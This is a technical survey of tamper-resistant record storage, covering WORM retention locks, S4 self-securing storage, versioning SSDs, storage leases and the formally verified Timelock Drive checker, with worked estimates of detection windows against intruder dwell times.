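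Under Rule 17a-4, a cloud provider that stores a broker-dealer's records can file a special undertaking with the SEC, promising to facilitate access to the records "within its ability" and not to impede it. The undertaking's text in the eCFR contains no promise to keep the records if the broker-dealer closes the account or stops paying. The rule also states that an agreement with an outside company does not relieve the broker-dealer of its own duty to preserve the records.

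### The five degrees of compromise

The table applies the five degrees to records that the store has already locked. It assumes that the lock works as the vendor describes.

| Adversary | SnapLock Enterprise | SnapLock Compliance | Object Lock, governance | Object Lock, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged user on the host | Records survive if the host holds no administrator credentials for the array | Records survive | Records survive if the host's credentials lack the bypass permission | Records survive |
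| Host's kernel | Same | Records survive | Same | Records survive |
| Store's administrator credentials | Administrator can delete files or whole volumes | Records survive while the clock is right | User with the bypass permission can delete records | Records survive unless someone closes the account |
| Store's software or firmware | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
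| Physical access | Thief can remove or destroy disks | Thief can remove or destroy disks | Depends on Amazon's data centres | Depends on Amazon's data centres |

Centera would have resembled a SnapLock array against the host, but EMC's description does not settle what its administrators could do.

The conditions in the first two rows are easy to violate. Backup software often runs on the host with credentials that can both write and delete, and which may also include the bypass permission. A script may also contain an administrator's password for the array. The host's account should only be able to add records, and administrators should reach the management interface from a separate machine on a separate network.

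Encryption can also make records unreadable without deleting them. NetApp warns that it cannot guarantee access to WORM files on encrypted drives or volumes if the customer loses the authentication key, and that too many failed attempts to unlock a drive can lock it permanently. Control over the keys therefore matters as much as control over deletion, even in Compliance mode.

All four columns are the same in the fourth row because the store's own software refuses the deletion. In 2022, NetApp had to repair a flaw in software of this kind, which it published as CVE-2022-23241. ONTAP 9.11.1 was the first release to support SnapLock on FlexGroup volumes, which spread one file system over several parts of a cluster. On those volumes, a remote attacker with a valid login could modify or delete WORM data before its retention period ended, until a later patch release fixed the flaw. Every archive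 that adds features to its software runs the same risk, so the incident does not show that SnapLock is worse than its rivals. Because of this risk, a buyer should apply security updates to the archive quickly.

### The case against software on rewritable disks

Researchers at IBM predicted this kind of trouble before these products were widespread. In *Content Immutable Storage*, Hsu, Huang and Ong (2004) objected to new archives that relied on "function-rich software" to protect rewritable disks. They thought such products were too weak, given how much an insider might gain from altering a record.

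They did not want to go back to optical discs, which they considered too slow and costly for the volume of records. They thought magnetic disks could work if the component that enforces the ban on overwriting met stricter conditions. It should be small enough to verify, and separate from complicated features such as storage virtualisation, which presents many disks as one. If they shared memory, a fault in one of those features could corrupt the enforcing component. All requests should have to pass through the enforcing component, for example because a physical lock binds it to the disks. Preferably, the system should also check every operation as it happens.

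The flaw in SnapLock's support for FlexGroup volumes fits this warning well, since it arose from the interaction between WORM and a feature for combining storage. Hsu and colleagues also recommended custom hardware for key parts, so that fewer people would have the expertise to attack it. This recommendation is less convincing, because fewer people would be able to examine the hardware too, and the few who understood it could include the insiders Hsu and colleagues feared most.

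Sion and Winslett made a broader objection three years later. They called the products of EMC, Hitachi, IBM, NetApp and Sun "soft-WORM" because each depended on software running on equipment that the owner controlled. In their scenario, the owner rewrites both a record and the checksums that would reveal the change, so the archive still passes its own tests when investigators arrive. They concluded that WORM storage is impossible without tamper-proof hardware. A later section discusses secure coprocessors, which are hardware of this kind.

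The vendors' own descriptions sometimes supported them. IBM wrote that its Archive Manager would not let anyone delete data early, short of physical destruction or "deliberate corruption of data or deletion of the Archive Manager database". An executive with a cooperative administrator might well consider corrupting the data or deleting the database.

NetApp answers that SnapLock is an integrated hardware and software product that does not accept other makers' disks, and that its Compliance mode protects records at the disk level. This makes an attack harder, because an administrator cannot wipe the disks with the array's own commands. It does not fully answer the objection, because the owner still has the disks on site. NetApp also states that Rule 17a-4 requires integrated hardware. That was a fair reading in 2003, but it has been out of date since 2019, when the SEC accepted software alone.

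A cloud service changes the argument more than any of these features because the owner of the records no longer owns the disks. A chief executive who could pressure the company's own administrators has much less influence over Amazon's. For the insider Sion and Winslett had in mind, Object Lock in compliance mode is probably a stronger obstacle than an on-site storage array. But the customer has to trust Amazon's software and staff instead, with little chance to inspect either.

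### What a compliance assessment covers

Vendors often publish a report from an independent assessor to show that a product satisfies the regulators. Cohasset, a consulting firm, produces many of these reports. Its *Pure Storage FlashBlade File Storage* assesses a disk array against the technical requirements of Rule 17a-4 and the corresponding rule for dealers in security-based swaps. It also takes into account the SEC's interpretations, which allow erasable disks if control codes prevent changes during the retention period.

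The assessor therefore answers the critics mainly on legal grounds, saying that the regulator allows this kind of storage and that the product has the functions the regulator requires. This is useful to broker-dealers. Before the 2022 amendments, a broker-dealer had to file a representation, from itself, the vendor or another expert, that its storage met the conditions. It no longer has to file one, but it still needs some basis for believing that its archive complies.

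The technical paragraph of the rule deals with the following:

- whether records are in a WORM format or have a full audit trail
- whether the system automatically verifies that it has stored records completely and accurately
- whether the firm can download records, and the information needed to find them, in a usable form
- whether a backup system or other redundancy keeps the records available

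Optical discs also need serial numbers and dates. The paragraph does not mention an adversary or require anyone to try to break into the store, read its source code, examine its firmware or find out who can install updates. An assessor may do more than the rule requires, but a buyer should not assume so unless the report describes the tests.

The firm's own duties are in a separate paragraph. A firm that uses WORM storage must have an audit system that accounts for how records enter the store and for any changes to them. A senior executive or an outside party must undertake to provide the records if the firm fails to. A product assessment can hardly cover these duties, because they depend on the customer. It cannot show that the customer chose Compliance mode, set the clock correctly or kept the administrator's password off the host.

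A buyer can test a retention lock by applying it to a test record for a week and asking the most powerful administrator to delete the record, shorten its retention period and change the system clock. Each attempt should fail and leave an entry in a log that the same administrator cannot edit. This trial reveals whether someone left the lock in the weaker mode, but not whether the software has unknown flaws.

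### Retention and the right to erasure

European data-protection law gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in certain circumstances, unless European or national law obliges the company to keep it. A US rule such as 17a-4 does not by itself count as such an obligation, so a firm operating in both the US and Europe can face conflicting demands.

NetApp says SnapLock helps customers meet the European regulation, which does include protection against unauthorised changes. But a store in SnapLock's compliance mode cannot carry out a justified erasure request before the retention date. The SEC's 2003 advice to give undated records a permanent retention period makes this worse, because a careless upload could lock someone's personal data for good.

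The simplest precaution is to lock each record for the shortest period the law allows and extend the lock if a court case requires it. The company should also keep out of the archive any personal data it has no duty to retain. Some companies encrypt each person's data under a separate key and destroy the key when they have to erase the data. Hartel and colleagues distrusted this method because a dishonest executive could abuse it, so the system that holds the keys needs the same checks as the archive.

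## Keeping every version inside the storage device

A retention lock suits finished records, such as a trade confirmation or a closed log file, but programs keep rewriting most files on a working server. Versioned storage also works for these files because it keeps their earlier versions. The Elephant file system managed versions in the host's kernel. Strunk and colleagues moved versioning into the storage device and called the result self-securing storage.

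Their prototype, S4, was a separate server that hosts reached over a network. It stored objects, each containing one file or directory. A translation program let Linux machines use S4 as an ordinary file server through NFS, a common protocol for sharing files. The researchers thought the same principles would work in a disk drive, although access control and recovery are harder when a device handles only numbered blocks and not files.

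### How S4 handles an overwrite

Because an intruder may control the host, S4 keeps history without waiting for any instruction from it. Suppose the intruder overwrites Tuesday's log entries on Friday:

1. The host sends S4 a request to write the cleaned-up text. S4 checks that the user may write to the file, and an intruder with administrator rights passes this check.
2. S4 adds the request to its own audit log, with the command's arguments, the client machine and the user.
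3. S4 writes the new text to an empty part of the disk and leaves the old block where it was.
4. S4 notes in a journal that the new block has replaced the old one. The old block now belongs to the history pool, the store of past versions.
5. The detection window for the old block begins. If the window is 30 days, S4 cannot reuse that space until 30 days after Friday.

S4's read commands accept an optional time, so on Monday an administrator can ask for the log as it stood on Thursday. S4 also keeps the intruder's version, and comparing the two shows which lines the intruder wanted to hide.

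S4 makes a new version at every write. Versioning file systems generally make one only when a program closes the file, which saves space but relies on the host to report the closing, and a hostile kernel could never report it. S4 also has no way to exempt a file from versioning. Users might like to exempt temporary files, but an intruder could then keep break-in tools in the unversioned area without leaving a copy behind.

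Elephant's Keep Landmarks policy saved space by discarding versions that looked unimportant. Strunk and colleagues rejected discarding any versions within the detection window, because an intruder could exploit almost any rule for choosing which ones to keep and make the device discard the evidence.

Unlike the old versions, the audit log records reads as well as writes, so after an intrusion an administrator can list the files that a compromised machine requested from the device. The log misses reads that the host answers from its own cache, because these never reach S4. It could also record the wrong machine, because NFS gave no assurance of who had sent a request.

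### Fitting the versions on the disk

S4 uses a log-structured layout, writing all new data sequentially into free areas called segments. This suits versioning well because the device never has to move old data out of the way first. A background program called the cleaner later frees the space used by data that has been in the history pool for longer than the detection window.

Keeping old versions of the file system's own records was harder. For each file, a file system keeps a small record called an inode, which lists where the file's blocks are on the disk. A large file has too many blocks for one inode to list, so the inode points to further lists, called indirect blocks. *Enabling Dynamic Security Management of Networked Systems via Device-Embedded Security* (Ganger, 2007) gives the example of a file named log.txt, in which a program overwrites one block several times. Each new version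 of the block has a new address, so the indirect block that lists it must change, and so must the inode that points to the indirect block. A conventional versioning system keeps a full copy of both for every overwrite.

One small write to a very large file with three levels of indirect blocks could require four new blocks and a new inode. In early experiments, Strunk and colleagues found that changing a large file this way could increase disk use up to fourfold. File systems that create a version only when a file is closed mostly avoid this overhead, but S4 could not do the same.

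S4 uses journal-based metadata. For each change, it writes one short journal entry with the addresses of the old and new blocks. It keeps complete copies of the inode and indirect blocks only at occasional checkpoints. To recreate an older state, it starts from a checkpoint and works backwards through the entries. S4 keeps these entries for the whole detection window, whereas ordinary journaling file systems delete theirs once the changes are safely on disk. Old versions are slower to access than current ones, but an administrator needs them far less often.

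### Commands that can erase history

Three S4 commands can override the protection. SetWindow changes the length of the detection window, and Flush removes all versions of all objects between two chosen times. FlushO does the same for a single object.

The physical switch that Strunk and colleagues suggested would stop every remote attacker, but it is awkward for a company whose disks are in a distant data centre. Cryptographic keys are more practical there. Ganger describes a way to use them with a disk attached directly to an untrusted host, in a related project that put an intrusion detector inside the storage device. The administrator's commands pass through the host in an encrypted tunnel, so the host does not control them. A hostile host could still block both the commands and the device's alerts, so an administrator should treat silence from the device as a warning.

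S4 also records administrative commands in its audit log, so an early erasure should leave an entry. This helps against a dishonest administrator if somebody else reads the log.

Old versions create a privacy problem too, because a user can no longer fully delete an embarrassing draft. S4 lets users mark a file so that only the device's administrator can read its old versions. This also limits what an intruder can recover with a stolen user account.

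### What it cost in speed

Strunk and colleagues compared S4 with ordinary NFS servers running Linux and FreeBSD. They used PostMark, which imitates a mail or web server by creating, reading and deleting many small files, and a second benchmark that unpacks and compiles a program. S4 performed about as well as the other servers.

Auditing slowed S4 by 1% to 3% on the two application benchmarks. In a narrower test on 10,000 small files, it slowed creation and deletion by just under 3% and reading by 7.2%. Reading slowed more because the audit entries lay between the files on the disk, so S4 had to fetch more segments to read the same files.

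Cleaning reduced performance much more. With the cleaner running constantly alongside PostMark, performance fell by about 50% in the worst case, against roughly 34% for a standard log-structured file system. In the researchers' example, live files fill 60% of the disk and history another 20%. Cleaning reduces performance by 43% when the disk is 60% full and by 53% when it is 80% full, so keeping history adds 10 percentage points. The researchers had not tuned the cleaner, and they expected it to run mostly while the disk was idle. A server that is busy day and night would have fewer idle periods.

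These tests ran on a 600-megahertz processor and a 9-gigabyte magnetic disk, so they are a poor guide to the speed of a modern product. They do show that recording history adds little overhead, but reclaiming the space can add a lot when the disk is nearly full.

### Working out the detection window

A buyer can estimate the detection window with one division:

detection window in days = history space ÷ data written per day

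Strunk and colleagues set aside 10 gigabytes for history, a fifth of a 50-gigabyte disk. One study of file servers had found writes of about 143 megabytes a day per server, which would fill that space in about 70 days. A study of Windows NT machines had found 1 gigabyte a day, which would fill it in 10 days. The 70 and 10 days are slight underestimates because the calculation includes writes that create new files, which add nothing to the history until someone changes or deletes them.

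Storing only the differences between versions, and compressing them, can lengthen the window. When the researchers did this with a week of daily copies of S4's own program code, the same space held five times as much history, which would turn their 10-gigabyte estimates into windows of 50 to 470 days. Program code changes little from day to day and compresses well, so the gain would be smaller for photographs and video, which compress poorly. Storing differences also saves nothing when ransomware replaces a file with an encrypted copy, because the two have nothing in common. S4 did not yet include either technique.

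For example, a present-day server that has 800 gigabytes for history and writes 20 gigabytes a day can keep old versions for 800 ÷ 20 = 40 days.

Whether 40 days is enough depends on how long intruders go unnoticed, which the Google-owned security firm Mandiant calls dwell time. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time across its investigations in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases involving North Korean IT workers, whom Mandiant groups with the threats that seek long-term access. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program for keeping access to a network, lasted 393 days on average.

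| Intrusions in 2025 | Days until detection | History space needed at 20 GB a day | Within a 40-day window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, median | 14 | 280 GB | Yes |
| Espionage, median | 122 | 2,440 GB | No |
| North Korean IT workers, median | 122 | 2,440 GB | No |
| BRICKSTORM, average | 393 | 7,860 GB | No |

A median is a weak target for a design, because half the intrusions last longer. The figures also exclude intrusions that are still undetected. Published medians can differ too. Rosenblum and colleagues cite five days for 2024, less than half of Mandiant's global figure for that year. The median has fallen over the long term. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that Mandiant's median was 146 days in 2015, so a 40-day window would have been too short for most of that year's cases.

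Dwell time starts when the intruder gets in, but the detection window starts when someone overwrites the data. This difference helps defenders against ransomware, because a gang may wait for weeks before encrypting the files but usually wants the victim to know once it has. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers were the first to tell the victim 44% of the time. Even a short window may therefore be enough to restore the files. But a spy who edits the log on the first day and then stays for four months only needs the edit to go unnoticed until the window ends.

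The window must also leave time for the investigation. *RSSD* (Reidys, Liu and Huang, 2022) studied 144 major ransomware attacks and found that fewer than a quarter of the victims had a forensic analysis of their storage. Those analyses took 40 days on average. In the example, evidence from the day of the break-in could disappear long before the analysts finished. An administrator who detects an intrusion should immediately lengthen the window or copy the history elsewhere.

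Keeping 393 days of every change would be expensive, but logs are much smaller. If the server writes 100 megabytes of logs a day, 393 days of logs take up about 39 gigabytes. Mandiant advises companies to send logs to central storage immediately and keep them for longer than the usual 90 days. It therefore makes sense to keep logs in an append-only store for a long period and use a shorter detection window for everything else.

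### When an adversary fills the history space

An intruder can make the server write much faster than the normal rate assumed in the division above. Reidys and colleagues calculate that a drive accepting 2.2 gigabytes a second would fill a terabyte in 7.8 minutes. User quotas do not help much, because they do not count the space taken up by old versions.

Strunk and colleagues considered three things a device could do once the history pool was full, and rejected all of them:

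- *Delete the oldest versions early.* The device keeps working, but the intruder can destroy any old version by writing enough new data.
- *Stop making new versions.* The old data survives, but administrators can no longer see what the intruder does next or separate it from honest changes.
- *Refuse any request that needs a new version.* The history stays complete, but nobody can change a file, so the intruder has shut down the service.

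They proposed that the device look for probable abuse before the pool was full and slow down requests from the machine responsible, so that other machines could keep working and a person would have time to step in. They offered no evidence that this works, and wrote that "experience will show how well this works in practice".

Throttling helps only if the history pool has spare space. If the server with 800 gigabytes of history space guarantees the full 40 days, normal writing already fills the pool, and any surge forces the device into one of the three bad responses. A guarantee of 30 days would use 600 gigabytes and leave 200 spare. At 2.2 gigabytes a second, the spare space would last about a minute and a half. If the device limited the suspect machine to ten times the server's normal rate, or 200 gigabytes a day, the space would last just over a day. That is enough time for an administrator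 to respond on a weekday, but perhaps not over a long holiday.

The limit also has to allow for legitimate surges in writes, such as a major software upgrade or a database reload. Throttling by machine works best when a store serves many machines. If a disk has only one host, slowing the intruder also slows every legitimate program on that host.

An intruder can also shorten the window while staying below the limit. If the server's daily writes double, its 40-day window shrinks to 20 days, and the device may not detect anything unusual. A buyer should ask for an alert whenever the projected window falls below the guaranteed one, whatever the cause.

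### Solid-state drives

S4 had to be designed to write new data to a fresh place, but a solid-state drive (SSD) does this anyway because flash memory cannot overwrite data in place. The drive writes in small units called pages, often 4 kilobytes each, but can erase only whole blocks of pages. When a program changes a page, the drive's firmware writes the new contents to an empty page and marks the old one as invalid. The old data stays on the chip until a process called garbage collection copies any valid pages out of the block and erases the whole block.

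An ordinary SSD isn't guaranteed to keep invalid pages for any set time, so researchers have changed the firmware to keep them longer. The group's page *Defend Against Ransomware with Storage Innovations* lists three of its designs: FlashGuard (2017), TimeSSD (2019) and RSSD (2022). TimeSSD is the drive from Project Almanac.

FlashGuard kept data that ransomware was likely to have encrypted. Ransomware has to read a file before encrypting it, and Zhu and colleagues point out that FlashGuard did not protect data that an attacker deleted without reading. Wiper malware, which aims only to destroy data, works this way, and an intruder who clears a log may do the same. TimeSSD kept overwritten data more generally and compressed it to save space.

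#### RSSD and the discard command

Reidys and colleagues then examined the assumptions behind these drives, including that an attacker would work quickly enough for a few days of history to be sufficient. They replayed recorded workloads on a 1-terabyte SSD to measure how long it could keep old data. Depending on the workload, the drive kept it for 0.9 to 11.2 days with half the capacity in use, and 0.12 to 7.4 days with 80% in use. Ransomware that spread its attack over a longer period could therefore outlast the stored history.

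Another assumption concerned the discard command, also called trim. An operating system uses it to tell an SSD that it no longer needs certain data, which helps the drive reclaim space efficiently. The earlier designs preserved overwritten data but treated discarded data less carefully, so a compromised host could use an ordinary discard to make the drive erase old data. RSSD still accepts the command, because SSDs benefit from it, but assigns fresh pages to the affected addresses and keeps the old pages as history.

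To keep history for longer, RSSD compresses and encrypts old versions and sends them to a remote server or cloud service over a network connection inside the drive that the host cannot control. RSSD also logs storage operations in order, so that an investigator can reconstruct the attack. A prototype on a programmable circuit board restored data after several replayed ransomware attacks.

Remote storage makes the history pool much larger, but it is still finite. During a flood of writes, the drive can safely free a local page only after sending a copy, so network speed limits how quickly it can free space. The owner also has to pay for everything the intruder writes. The remote service becomes part of the trusted computing base, too. Reidys and colleagues assume that only the owner or a trusted user can reach the data there, but many attackers steal those users' credentials. A retention lock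 on the remote copies would reduce this risk.

#### LAST and the order of deletion

Zhu and colleagues designed LAST to keep the history on the drive and use the space better. They observed that earlier versioning SSDs often erased the wrong pages. TimeSSD, for example, recorded invalid pages in compact structures called Bloom filters, which can show that a page belongs to a group but not the order in which the pages became invalid. In one test, the pages that TimeSSD erased had been in the history, on average, for only 63% as long as the oldest page on the drive.

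LAST separates data that replaces something from data written to an address for the first time. It stores the replacements in the order they arrive, which is also the order in which the older pages became history. When the drive runs short of space, LAST erases the pages that the earliest group of replacements replaced. It treats a discard as if the host had overwritten the data with zeros, so discarded data enters the history in the same way.

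The order matters because losing a few pages can make a file useless. The researchers created 1,000 files, deleted them halfway through each workload and checked how many of their pages remained at the end. LAST had kept every page, while TimeSSD had kept 41.6%.

LAST also preserves versions that would otherwise be lost in the drive's memory cache. SSDs hold recent writes in fast memory before moving them to flash, and a second write to the same address can replace the first before it reaches flash. Storing every write separately in the cache prevents this, but in tests it roughly doubled the average response time. LAST avoids most of this slowdown by reserving part of the cache for reads and by moving writes to flash whenever the drive is not busy.

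LAST kept old data for an average of 52.6 days, compared with 32.6 days for TimeSSD. Its response times were 1.5% longer than an ordinary SSD's, or 5.1% longer during garbage collection. However, the researchers measured this on a 512-gigabyte drive in a software emulator, using eleven recorded workloads, and had not built a physical drive.

Retention also varied widely around the average. The longest was 126.4 days, for a workload that wrote about 1 gigabyte a day. One mail server wrote 141.5 gigabytes a day. If duplicates weren't removed, even a drive holding only history would keep less than four days of that server's writes. For a busy server, dividing the space available for history by the server's daily writes therefore gives a better estimate of retention than the average does.

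The 52.6 days is an observed average, not a guaranteed detection window, because LAST deletes the oldest versions when space runs out. This is one of the responses that Strunk and colleagues rejected. Zhu and colleagues argue that users would notice a flood of writes because the drive would slow down and its free space would shrink, and that a slow attack would take so long that somebody would probably detect it. The argument about slow attacks is reasonable for large drives, but the one about floods is weak, because a fast drive can fill in minutes and nobody may be watching at night. LAST relies on other systems to detect such floods.

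#### Trusting the firmware

All these designs trust the drive's firmware. Zhu and colleagues assume that digital signatures and a check at start-up prevent anyone from replacing it, and that a security administrator holds the credential for managing old versions. These are sensible requirements to put to a vendor, but signed firmware can still contain mistakes, and the discard problem arose without any change to the firmware. Rosenblum and colleagues take that problem as a reason to move version management out of the trusted part of the drive and leave only a small checker there.

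### What reaches products

Versioning inside the drive seems to have had little effect on what companies can buy. In their conference slides on DeftPunk, Wang, Song and colleagues, engineers at the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, list common protections against ransomware. Their examples inside the drive are two research papers, FlashGuard and RSSD, while their examples for virtual disks are commercial services from Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft that offer scheduled snapshots. Zhu and colleagues write that RSSD needs network hardware that commercial SSDs do not have.

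A snapshot preserves the state of a disk at one moment. Strunk and colleagues accepted frequent snapshots as a way to build self-securing storage, provided that the store keeps them for the whole detection window. But snapshots miss data that is both written and deleted between them. If a disk takes hourly snapshots at 2:00 and 3:00, neither will contain a tool that an intruder installs at 2:05 and deletes at 2:40, or log lines that the host writes at 2:10 and the intruder removes at 2:30. The audit log in S4 would show that something had changed, but most snapshot services do not log every disk request.

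An attacker who takes over the account that controls snapshots may also be able to delete them. Because ransomware gangs go after backups, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends keeping backups in immutable storage with a separate login system, so that a stolen company password does not also give access to them. Someone choosing a snapshot service should ask who can delete a snapshot or shorten the time it is kept, and whether a compliance-mode lock can stop that person.

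For most buyers, the closest available substitute for S4 is therefore a product that takes frequent locked snapshots of ordinary files, combined with an append-only store that receives log lines as the host writes them. The disk space needed for snapshots is calculated as for S4, except that if a program rewrites the same block fifty times between two snapshots, only the last version takes up space, so the same disk can hold a longer but coarser history.

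## Reducing the trusted part to a small checker

S4 and the versioning SSDs depend on complicated versioning software inside the device, where a mistake such as the discard problem can lose the history. A smaller group of designs keeps most of the work outside the trusted part and trusts only the component that refuses overwrites.

Hsu and colleagues asked in 2004 for an enforcing component that was small enough to verify and that no request could bypass. They also wanted a narrow interface between the trusted part and everything else, so that only legitimate requests get through and errors on one side do not spread to the other. They thought a simple existing interface would do. But they gave no design. The component, though small, has to keep track of which blocks it must protect, and a 1-terabyte disk has about 244 million blocks of 4 kilobytes each.

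### Storage leases

*Protecting Data Integrity with Storage Leases* (Vahldiek, Elnikety and colleagues, 2011) proposed an early solution. A program that writes a block can attach a lease, which is an expiry date, and the disk's firmware rejects every write to that block until the date has passed. Programs can extend a lease but not shorten it, and a lease with no end turns the block into WORM storage. The firmware needs no information about files or versions. It keeps one 16-bit date for each 4-kilobyte block, using less than 0.05% of the disk.

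The firmware also needs to know the date, but a battery-powered clock would make the disk more expensive. So in this design, the host passes on time certificates signed by a trusted server, and the firmware moves its clock forward when it receives a valid one. An intruder cannot forge the certificates, and withholding them only slows the clock, which makes the leases last longer.

A lock that nobody can remove lets an intruder fill the disk with junk, as with VaultFS. Vahldiek and colleagues therefore limit how fast programs can take out leases. They measure each lease by the amount of data multiplied by the length of the lease, and the administrator sets the limit once, when installing the disk. For a disk with capacity C and expected life L, on which somebody will detect an intrusion within time T, this limit lets an intruder use up at most 1% of the disk's total:

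R = 0.01 × C × L ÷ T

With 1 terabyte, five years and 30 days, R is 0.01 × 1 × 1,825 ÷ 30, or about 0.61 terabyte-days per day. That is enough to put 20 gigabytes a day under 30-day leases. An intruder who went unnoticed for 30 days could waste about 18 terabyte-days, for example by locking 10 gigabytes for five years. If an attack lasts longer and does more damage, the owner can reset all the leases with a switch on the disk's circuit board, which no software can operate.

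Vahldiek and colleagues tested leases only in a disk simulator. On a plain magnetic disk, recorded workloads ran at 82% to 93% of normal speed. Random writes ran at slightly less than half speed because the disk had to fetch the lease before each write. Keeping the leases in a small amount of flash memory inside the disk reduced the slowdown to under 1%.

The project page *Protecting Persistent Data* lists a 2015 patent on storage leases. The group then moved on to a more general system. *Guardat*, by Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues, describes this system as enforcing separate policies for each file in the storage layer. More flexible policies increase what must be trusted, because enforcement then also depends on any outside information that a policy uses.

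The code for storage leases is small, but it runs inside the disk's ordinary firmware, so all of that firmware stays in the trusted computing base. The fixed expiry date also suits a backup that the owner means to keep for a month, but it works less well for a working file, because nobody knows how long a saved version will stay current. If the lease lasts 40 days and the file does not change for a year, the file is unprotected for most of the year unless some program keeps renewing the lease.

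### Timelock Drive's three states

Rosenblum and colleagues also considered renewing the locks on all current data, but thought this would slow the disk too much. In their Timelock Drive, the countdown on a block's lock starts only when the host gives up the block.

Timelock Drive is an ordinary magnetic disk or SSD behind a small controller, the checker. Every command from the host has to pass through the checker, which treats each block as being in one of three states:

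| State | Can the host write to the block? | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | The host locks the block |
| Frozen | No | The host releases the block |
| Countdown | No | The lock period runs out, and the block is free again |

The host chooses the lock period when it locks a block, but the period starts only when the block is released. Suppose the host stores Tuesday's log entries in a block with a 40-day lock. It can keep the block frozen for as long as it needs, even several years. An intruder who takes over the kernel on Friday can release the block at once, but must then wait 40 days to overwrite it. No command shortens a lock, even for an administrator, so stolen credentials do not let the intruder overwrite the block sooner.

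The checker accepts only six commands: reading, writing, identifying the disk, flushing its buffers, changing locks, and rebuilding the lock records after a restart. It doesn't accept a discard command, so it doesn't have the weakness found in the earlier SSDs. It also doesn't accept commands to erase the whole disk or install new firmware on it.

### Storing the lock records on an untrusted host

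Before each write, the checker must look up the block's state, so the disk must hold a record of every lock. An intruder who could edit these records could free any block, so the records need locks too. But a locked record could not be updated when the host releases a block.

Rosenblum and colleagues avoid the problem by never changing a record. The checker keeps an append-only log on the disk. Each lock or release adds an entry, and the latest entry for a block gives its state. Locking a block also locks the part of the log that contains its entry. One log block can list 1,020 data blocks, so the host saves space by locking and releasing blocks in batches.

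Searching the whole log before every write would be far too slow. The checker could keep every block's current state in memory, but at 8 bytes per 4-kilobyte block, it would need about 2 gigabytes per terabyte of disk, too much for a small chip. A smaller cache does not help much. With 1 megabyte, write-heavy workloads took over 30% longer in the researchers' tests.

The host therefore keeps these records, or metadata, in its own memory, even though an intruder may control it. The checker protects them with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a secret key. The key is 256 bits long and stays inside the checker. A write then goes as follows:

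1. The host sends the new data and the address, together with the metadata for that address and the keyed hash that the checker issued for it earlier.
2. The checker computes the hash again from the metadata, its secret key and a counter that it keeps for that piece of metadata.
3. If the two hashes differ, the checker rejects the write.
4. If they match, the metadata is genuine and current. The checker passes the write to the disk only if the block is free or its countdown has ended.

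Without the counter, an intruder could save a free block's metadata and its genuine hash, then present both after the host had locked the block. Presenting an old but once valid state as the current one is called a rollback. The counter goes up whenever the metadata changes, so the old hash no longer matches.

Only the key and the counters have to stay inside the checker, and the counters take up little room:

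- Each record takes 8 bytes, so a 4,096-byte metadata block holds 4,096 ÷ 8 = 512 records.
- The 512 data blocks and their metadata block take up 513 × 4,096 = 2,101,248 bytes.
- Each such group needs one 4-byte counter, so the counters need 4 ÷ 2,101,248 = 1/525,312 of the disk's capacity.
- For a terabyte, that is 10^12 ÷ 525,312 ≈ 1.9 million bytes, or about 2 megabytes.

A 4-byte counter runs out after about 4.3 billion changes. Rosenblum and colleagues calculate that nonstop writing to one block, at 10 milliseconds a write, would take 1.36 years to reach that limit. An SSD writes faster and could reach it sooner, but the locks would still hold. The checker would stop accepting writes, choose a new key and rebuild its counters by reading the log from the beginning, as it does after a power cut.

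### Why the last version before an intrusion survives

The checker has no information about files. A versioning program on the host decides where each version goes. When a file changes, the program writes the new version to a free block, locks that block and then releases the block with the old version. The program keeps its index of versions in an append-only log protected by the same locks.

An intruder who controls the host also controls the versioning program. Rosenblum and colleagues argue that the latest data survives anyway, and they consider each state that a block could be in when the intrusion begins:

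- *Free.* The block contains nothing that anyone needs.
- *Countdown.* The versioning program released the block before the intrusion, while it still worked properly, so it had already stored a newer version somewhere else. The old version may expire, but the newer one is safe.
- *Frozen.* The block contains the current version. The intruder can release it immediately, but cannot overwrite it until the full lock period has passed.

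The last version from before the intrusion therefore survives if the lock lasts longer than it takes to detect the intruder. With a 40-day lock and Mandiant's median of 14 days until detection, the owner would have 26 days left to stop the intruder and rescue the data. But a BRICKSTORM intrusion of average length, 393 days, would outlast the lock by almost a year. Rosenblum and colleagues cite a Google report in which at least 99% of intrusions were discovered within five months, and they suggest that storing six months of old data would greatly hinder ransomware gangs. On the example server that writes 20 gigabytes a day, six months of history would take about 3.6 terabytes.

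The argument is convincing, but it relies on the versioning program more than the researchers suggest when they place it outside the trusted computing base. In the countdown case, the program doesn't need to be trusted after the intrusion, but it must have worked correctly until then. If a bug had made it release a block without storing a newer version, the only copy could expire.

The argument also covers only data that the host has already locked. To save space, the versioning program locks new data in batches, and Rosenblum and colleagues use one-hour intervals. They consider the loss of up to an hour's data negligible, which is reasonable for a backup, but such a loss could be serious for a log. If the host locks its data at 2:00 and an intruder takes over the kernel at 2:50, the intruder can overwrite 50 minutes of new entries, including any that recorded the attack. Locking every write,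 as the researchers did in their speed tests, would mostly prevent this but use more space.

Timelock Drive's design also lacks anything like the rate limit on storage leases. It allows locks that never expire, which Rosenblum and colleagues suggest for cryptocurrency keys. An intruder could presumably put such locks on all the free space, so that the old data would survive but the disk would accept no new data. Buyers of a product based on Timelock Drive should ask for a rate limit and a physical way to reset the disk after an attack.

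### What the proof and the experiments cover

The checker is small enough that Rosenblum and colleagues could prove its main properties mathematically. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The checker is about 400 lines long, not counting lines that exist only for the proof.

They proved first that the code follows the three-state rules exactly, so no command can take a block straight from frozen to free. The proof compares an abstract version of the rules with the code that works on raw bytes. For any sequence of bytes B,

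abstract(transition(B)) = transition(abstract(B))

Changing the bytes and then reading the state gives the same result as reading the state and then applying the rule. They also proved that replaying the log after a power cut reproduces the same lock records as before.

AI has made proofs of this kind much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. However, Tolmach and Klaus point out in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They add that deciding what to specify and assume is now the harder part.

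Timelock Drive's model does not cover the last step of a write. Dafny cannot send commands to a disk, so an unverified Rust function passes them on. If that function sent an approved write to the wrong address, it could overwrite a frozen block, and the proof would still be valid. The function is probably short enough to check by hand, which is much better than checking a whole versioning system.

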